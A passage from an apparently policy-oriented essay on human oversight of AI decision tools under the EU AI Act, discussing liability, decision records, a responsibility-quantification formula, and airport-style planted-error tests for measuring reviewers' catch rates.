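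Estimating a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to about 71% to 87%. If one file in 100 contains a planted error and the reviewer handles 50 files a day, reaching 100 errors takes about 200 working days. Ten reviewers could do it in 20 days, but the result would measure the team's catch rate rather than any individual's. A team-level result is probably enough for Article 14, since an auditor wants to know whether the arrangement works.

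Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, then a test where the checklist doesn't give a clear result. That seems better than testing everything, as long as a completed checklist doesn't automatically count as a clear result. An auditor could require tests wherever a missed error would do serious harm and accept a checklist elsewhere.

They also warn that if the standards remain vague, small companies may avoid useful AI because they can't tell whether they would comply. Others may adopt whatever oversight is convenient and later defend it as the best possible.

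### A recruitment tool that "only supports" the recruiter

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes an assessment of a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The assessors used documents, a demonstration and interviews to map which information reached each person and what that person could do with it.

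The tool interviews candidates by chat. A separate module scores each answer, and the recruiter receives a ranked list. The provider classified the tool as high-risk but described its intended use as support for recruiters, who make the decisions themselves.

Recruiters could open a candidate's file and see each question, answer and score, which is more information than many reviewers get. But they couldn't change a score or the resulting ranking. A recruiter who disagreed with the ranking had to read the answers and work around it, while accepting it took almost no effort. For jobs with many applicants, recruiters might not have time to do anything else. Outside human assessors sometimes did the scoring instead of the software, and recruiters couldn't see when this had happened.

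The provider's own risk assessment focused on the software's accuracy and fairness and did not fully address automation bias. In practice, the risk of automation bias could pass to the municipality. Brännström and colleagues conclude that the statement of intended use promotes human oversight but also, intentionally or not, defers responsibility. They argue that a provider can't be fully absolved when it supplies the information the decision is based on. The provider could instead accept responsibility for specific parts of the process.

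The assessors considered three ways of using the tool. The recruiter would make the final decision in all three, but would contribute much more in some than in others.

| How the municipality uses the tool | What recruiters still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| To filter applicants before the usual process | Judge video interviews without the tool's score | They may not examine borderline candidates whom the tool rejected |
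| To score candidates alongside recruiters | Give their own assessment | No rule for combining the two assessments |
| To replace the video interviews | Choose from the tool's shortlist | No interview of their own to compare with the score |

The phrase "support for recruiters" could describe all three. A better statement of intended use would specify what evidence recruiters must have besides the tool's score. If the municipality then dropped the video interviews, it would be using the tool outside its instructions, and holding the municipality responsible for the result would be fair.

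The assessment took place before deployment, so it didn't measure how often recruiters followed wrong scores. One of the paper's authors co-owns the auditing firm, which was paid for the assessment. Three months later, people at the municipality reported that it had added formal checkpoints and new documentation routines to its hiring process.

### The case for a general rule

Article 14 is vague partly because it has to cover many kinds of work. As Langer and colleagues note, someone overseeing an autonomous vehicle may need to stay alert for hours, while someone reviewing job applications may need training in ethical reasoning. A fixed limit on cases per hour couldn't suit both. Laux and Ruschemeier would have preferred Article 14 to be even more general and cover every relevant cognitive bias, with the details depending on context.

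A general rule also protects people in fields that have no specialist regulator, and it gives each sector the same starting point. In aviation, for example, EASA is writing its own detailed specifications in response to the Act's requirements.

But aviation already had a powerful regulator and a long practice of testing crews in simulators. Recruitment has nothing comparable, and the draft European standard won't supply it because it isn't specific to any sector. The argument for a general rule therefore holds only where someone will fill in the details. In recruitment, each employer will decide how much time a recruiter needs, and will have a financial reason to keep it short.

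### Who pays when oversight fails

The AI Act provides for fines but not compensation, so an injured person has to use other laws, above all the revised *Product Liability Directive* (2024), which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, even if the provider supplies it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

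The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. In AESIA's two examples, a patient harmed by a wrong insulin dose could claim compensation, but a family wrongly refused aid could not. Nor could a candidate whom the recruitment tool ranked too low.

Several rules make it easier to prove a defect in a complex product. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The manufacturer can rebut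 each presumption.

A breach of Article 14 could count as a breach of a mandatory safety requirement, so a patient might win by showing that the pump's interface made wrong doses too hard to notice. This is another reason the content of the harmonised standard matters, since a provider that had followed it could reply that it is presumed to have met Article 14. Patients won't be able to rely on Article 14 at first, because the postponement means the directive will apply before Article 14 does, by about a year for Annex III systems and nearly 20 months for regulated products.

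The directive's rules on shared liability are especially important for joint decisions. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from either. A manufacturer also owes the full amount if a third party's mistake contributed to the damage, and only the victim's own fault can reduce it. The provider of a defective pump would therefore owe full compensation even if a doctor had overlooked the wrong dose. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only 33% of the compensation because the jury blamed the driver for the rest. Under the directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe injured bystanders their whole loss and could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law.

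The provider could still argue that the pump wasn't defective, because its instructions required a doctor to check every dose. But a court has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. A patient could cite the trial in Pakistan, in which planted errors lowered the scores of doctors trained to evaluate AI, as evidence that doctors miss some errors in normal use.

The directive does much less about the deployer, because a hospital that only uses the pump isn't its manufacturer. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. Courts could have presumed a causal link in some cases, for example where a deployer had failed to use or monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later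 that year. A patient who blames a hospital for giving its doctors too many doses to check must therefore prove under national law that the hospital was at fault and that this fault affected the decision.

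## Proposals for recording and measuring each party's part in a decision

A patient who blames a hospital for poor oversight of an AI has to show what the doctor did and whether the hospital had reason to expect its doctors to catch the AI's errors. A sector standard could require evidence of both. One proposal is a common record for every joint decision, and another is a formula for the human share of an outcome. Airports already test their security staff more directly, by planting fake weapons in X-ray images of passengers' bags.

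### Standardising the arrangement instead of the AI

Alibašić (2026), in *Toward a Standards Framework for Hybrid Intelligence Governance*, argues that the EU AI Act and the main voluntary frameworks regulate AI systems and call for human involvement, but don't govern how people and AI work together. For example, two cities could use the same budgeting software, with analysts in one reviewing every recommendation and analysts in the other reviewing only the unusual ones. Both cities may comply with Article 14, yet they would run different risks. Alibašić therefore wants standards to apply to the whole arrangement of people and AI. The draft European standard on human oversight, which DIN published three months later, addresses some of the same issues.

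The framework has three layers:

| Layer | What it governs | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How the AI presents its output | A confidence score, the model's limitations, alternative scenarios |
| Procedural | Who does which task | A written division of tasks, triggers for escalating a case, reasons for overrides, protocols for managing mental workload |
| Accountability | Who answers for the result | A record of each decision, an audit trail, rules on liability, a remedy for people harmed |

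Each organisation would decide how strict to be, depending on time pressure, the relative competence of the AI and the person, the legal consequences, and how many people the decision affects. It would be better for a sector body to make these choices once for all hospitals or all banks, because an organisation that is short of staff has a reason to choose lenient settings.

The framework's scope is also a problem, because it mainly covers arrangements in which the person and the AI assess a case separately or produce the decision together. If the AI only advises, the framework applies when the AI's output "substantively" shapes the decision, which depends partly on automation bias. So a hospital would have to measure that bias to find out whether the framework applied. A sector standard could avoid this by covering all AI advice on important decisions.

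### What the confidence thresholds decide

Alibašić uses the AI's confidence score to decide how much a person should do. The score must be calibrated, meaning outputs with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time.

| Calibrated confidence | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or higher | Audits the AI's decisions periodically, not one by one |
| 0.60 to 0.84 | Decides with the AI's help and records whether they followed its recommendation |
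| Below 0.60 | Decides, treating the AI as one source among several, and documents the decision independently of its recommendation |

This directs people's attention to the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest. But out of 1,000 outputs with a confidence of 0.85, about 150 will be wrong, and nobody will check most of them individually. That might be acceptable for sorting invoices but not for assessing patients with chest pain.

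Even a well-calibrated AI can be unsafe when the dangerous cases are rare. Suppose 2% of patients with a certain symptom have a serious illness. An AI that calls every patient healthy, with a confidence of 0.98, is perfectly calibrated. All its outputs would be in the top tier, and it would miss every patient who is ill. The thresholds therefore need to reflect the harm from each kind of error, as well as how often the AI is right.

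The top tier also creates legal difficulties. A European bank that let the AI decide its high-confidence loan applications would probably be making solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The tier also fits oddly with the framework, which mostly excludes decisions that an AI makes alone and a person reviews later.

Alibašić calls the thresholds "illustrative defaults" and expects organisations to adjust them. The framework is untested. Alibašić built it from existing literature and three illustrative cases, and acknowledges that it needs pilots and case studies.

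### A record for one loan

Alibašić's decision record has five fields. The table fills them in for an invented loan application in the middle tier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI system output | Refuse. Confidence 0.72. Model version 3.1. Inputs: credit score, declared income, 12 months of bank statements |
| Human interpretation | Income fell for five months during parental leave. The applicant's latest payslip shows full pay, and her employer confirmed this by phone |
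| Decision taken | Approve €9,000 over four years, contrary to the AI's recommendation |
| Reason for deviation | The AI treated a temporary fall in income as permanent |
| Authorisation chain | Loan officer A. Brandt, then credit manager L. Moreau |

This record would be useful in a dispute like the Uber drivers' case, because it shows that the officer found facts the software didn't have. It could also help the provider see what to fix, for example if dozens of records mention parental leave.

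However, the record omits how long the officer spent, whether they formed a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, and whether the applicant repaid the loan. Only officers who override the AI have to give a reason, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, extra effort discouraged people from making corrections. A sector standard could instead have officers enter a provisional decision before they see the AI's recommendation. The evidence that this improves decisions is mixed, but the bank would at least learn how often the AI changes officers' minds.

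### Complete records and missed errors

To assess whether an organisation follows the framework, an auditor would start with a checklist of whether the required elements exist. The auditor would then measure how well they work, against these targets:

- at least 95% of overrides fully documented
- at least 90% of decision records complete
- at least 85% of escalations on time
- a calibration error of no more than 0.10
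- at least 80% on a measure of whether affected people can get a remedy

The calibration target is loose because outputs labelled 0.85 could be right only 75% of the time and still meet it. More importantly, none of the targets measures whether reviewers catch the AI's errors.

Two teams of loan officers might each handle 1,000 applications, with the AI wrong on 50 in each set. If one team corrected 40 of the errors and the other corrected five, their catch rates would be 80% and 10%. Both teams would still score 100% on documentation if they completed every record and explained every override. For the weaker team's 45 missed errors, the records would show that the officer considered the file and agreed with the AI, just as they would if the AI had been right.

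The final part of the assessment looks at outcomes, such as whether harmful results have become rarer. This could eventually reveal bad loans that the weaker team approved, but not good applicants it refused, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. Outcomes may also improve because the provider has updated the AI, even if the reviewers have become less careful.

Alibašić's plan for a pilot has a similar weakness. A mid-sized city would use the framework for its budget for about a year, then compare how fairly it treated different neighbourhoods before and after. But the pilot's criteria for success are a completed checklist, met targets and staff who find the framework usable, so it could succeed without improving any decisions. Decision records are still worth requiring because investigators need them to reconstruct what happened, but they aren't evidence of effective oversight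 by themselves.

### A formula for the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to measure how much a person contributes to the outcomes of decisions made jointly with an AI. If the AI's output is always enough to predict the final decision, the person has contributed nothing. The harder the decision is to predict from that output, the larger the person's contribution.

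They measure this unpredictability with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. The human share is then

Share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the final decision and Y is all the automation's variables, including the information it collected, its analysis and the action it chose. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the decision, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known.

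Suppose an AI recommends approving half of all applications and refusing the other half, and a reviewer overrides 2% of its recommendations at random. The final decisions are also split evenly, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the AI's recommendation is known, the final decision has a 98% chance of matching it, and the remaining uncertainty is −(0.98 log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 log₂ 0.02), or about 0.14 bits. The reviewer's share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the total, or about 0.14.

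| Share of recommendations overridden at random | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

A reviewer who tosses a coin for every application overrides half of the recommendations and gets the maximum score of 1. One who always reverses the AI's recommendation gets 0, because the AI's output still predicts every decision.

The formula also treats good and bad overrides alike. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, equally often in each direction, a reviewer who corrects every error scores 0.14. So does a reviewer who overrides 2% of its outputs at random and mostly introduces new errors.

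Douer and Meyer would probably reply that they are measuring only causal responsibility. The coin-tosser does determine the outcomes and would deserve the blame for them. They present the model as an additional tool for comparing designs and policies, not as a test of individual reviewers. When they apply it to a design, they assume a rational person who knows how accurate the AI is and makes the best use of all the information, which rules out tossing coins. The score then estimates how much a competent person could contribute.

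In the model's main example, the person's share in the decision falls below 20% if the AI is more than twice as good as the person at telling two kinds of case apart, and is close to zero if the AI is more than three times as good. A regulator who requires a human reviewer in such a system may create a moral crumple zone, in which the reviewer is blamed for outcomes they had little control over.

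The model also assumes that people and systems behave consistently over time. For reviewers who are still learning or get tired, Douer and Meyer advise treating the result with caution and checking how much it changes under different assumptions. The model ignores time pressure too, so it gives the same score to an operator who must authorise each action and one who can only veto it, although Baum and Laux consider the difference between these roles fundamental. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a demonstration of the model, describes the analysis as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real life.

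### When a larger share means worse decisions

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students judged whether a rectangle came from a group of mostly short "intact" items or mostly long "defective" ones, while a red or green light showed an automated system's classification. Each student worked with two systems, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half the students and hard for the rest.

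| Student's task | System | Best possible human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model's predictions were close except when students with the hard task used the accurate system. Those students' share was almost four times what it should have been, because they relied too much on their own weak judgment when they would have done better to follow the light every time.

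A standard that set a minimum human share in decisions could make them worse, because reviewers could reach the minimum by overriding the AI more often, whether or not it was wrong.

### Judging a single decision

An average share also can't show who was responsible for a single decision. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS reported losing over $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk system, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring such a warning, given how many warnings are false.

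One proposal is to measure separately how much of the information came from the person and how reasonable the person's action was. Its worked example could describe a fraud alert. The chance of fraud is 72% based only on the alert, and 1% based only on what the employee has seen. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the employee's estimate, so the employee's share of the information is 79%. The employee dismisses the alert, and the transaction turns out to be fraudulent.

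To judge the action, Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to a correct decision, −10 to a false accusation and −20 to a missed fraud. Dismissing the alert has an expected value of 7.6 points, and acting on it has an expected value of −8.4. Dismissing it therefore gets the maximum reasonableness score of 1, even though the result was bad. Scoring the action by its expected value helps counter the hindsight bias that affects juries in malpractice cases.

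But the score depends on an arbitrary choice of units. It compares the exponentials of the expected values, so acting on the alert scores almost 0. Dividing every payoff by ten would leave their relative importance unchanged but raise that score to about 0.20. A court would also need to know what the employee had seen and how strong that evidence was. Alibašić's record could supply some of this, but an employee who writes it after something has gone wrong has a reason to exaggerate. The method is probably most useful for making experts state their assumptions about false alarms and costs.

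### How airports plant fake threats

A seeded-error test measures how many errors a reviewer misses, which neither a record nor a formula does. Airport security has used a similar method, threat image projection, for years.

At airport security, the X-ray machine's software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the images of some passengers' bags. Airports usually do this for 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. When the security officer viewing the images (the screener) presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again without the fake, and if not, staff search the bag. The system records whether the screener caught each fake.

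The fakes also help keep screeners alert, because real bombs are extremely rare and people are worse at noticing things they hardly ever see. In the EU, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must have more training and pass a test before returning (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

The data can also help set working conditions. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, cites a study of threat-image data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Article 14 and the draft standards lack this kind of evidence for a limit on reviewers'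 caseloads.

### What the airport data show

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more fakes also did better in the covert tests. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's detection rate for fakes.

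The fakes were easier to find than the real items used in the covert tests. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, while their average detection rate for fakes was higher and eventually passed 90%. A screener who catches 90% of fakes therefore shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats.

Unrealistic images are one reason. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and the screeners judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. The effect on scores seems small. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimate that screeners would have missed 12.8% of the fakes instead of 11.7% if none had been badly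 aligned.

Familiarity may matter too, because screeners see some of the same fakes repeatedly. As scores at the airport rose, they became less useful for telling screeners apart. In the first half-year, a screener had to see 93 fakes for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. By the last half-year it took 189 fakes, and more than four-fifths of the screeners had seen too few to reach 0.8, the minimum psychologists recommend if a score has consequences for an individual.

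The system also didn't measure false alarms properly, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. A screener who rejected every bag would have a perfect detection rate. Once the system reveals that a bag contains no fake, a screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing covert tests as well.

### What a hospital or bank would need

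The X-ray machines in this study had no automatic explosive detection, so the fakes tested only whether screeners found threats. To test whether staff catch an AI's mistakes, a hospital or bank would have to plant a case together with a wrong AI output.

A breast-screening programme could take old mammograms from women with confirmed cancers that the AI had missed, put invented names on them, and add them to the radiologists' normal work. Whole images would not look artificial, as a pasted-in tumour can. The software would have to withdraw each case as soon as the radiologist entered a decision, before anyone tried to contact the patient. Airport screening shows that live testing, which AESIA's guide rules out, can work when the fake item appears only on the screen.

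A bank would find it harder to get cases with a known answer, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could instead plant factual errors, such as a credit score that counts another person's debts, and include documents in the file that reveal the mistake. This would test whether officers notice wrong data but not whether they judge risk well.

In either case, the provider would have to help, because the planted errors should resemble those the AI makes. Even then, they can only represent the kinds of error that somebody has already found. Small hospitals and banks would struggle to build and refresh a collection of planted errors alone, so a sector body could maintain a shared one. British airports have outside support of this kind. QinetiQ, a defence and security company, says it has supported the regulated programme for cabin baggage for more than 20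 years.

The test should also be permanent, because reviewers who know they are being tested are more alert, and real cases benefit from that too.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose a hospital wants to distinguish reviewers who catch 80% of the AI's errors from those who catch 60%. It plants equally difficult errors and sets a pass mark between the two rates. The table shows how often chance would put a reviewer in the wrong group.

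| Seeded errors | Pass mark | An 80% reviewer fails | A 60% reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 20% | 13% |
| 50 | 36 | 6% | 5% |
| 100 | 71 | 1% | 1% |

About 50 errors per reviewer would therefore be enough for most purposes. If a reviewer handles 50 cases a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, reaching that number would take about ten working weeks. The airport needed more because the differences between its screeners were smaller and some fakes were much harder to spot than others.

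Comparing two working arrangements, such as a heavy and a light caseload, requires more errors because both catch rates are uncertain. The hospital would need about 80 errors in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. A team of ten could process that many in eight working days per arrangement.

The hospital would also have to include cases in which the AI is known to be right. Otherwise, reviewers could pass by rejecting every output. Wrong overrides are rarer than missed errors, so measuring them takes many more cases. If reviewers wrongly overrode 10 of 500 correct outputs, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4%. If the AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, that range corresponds to about 10 to 38 new errors.
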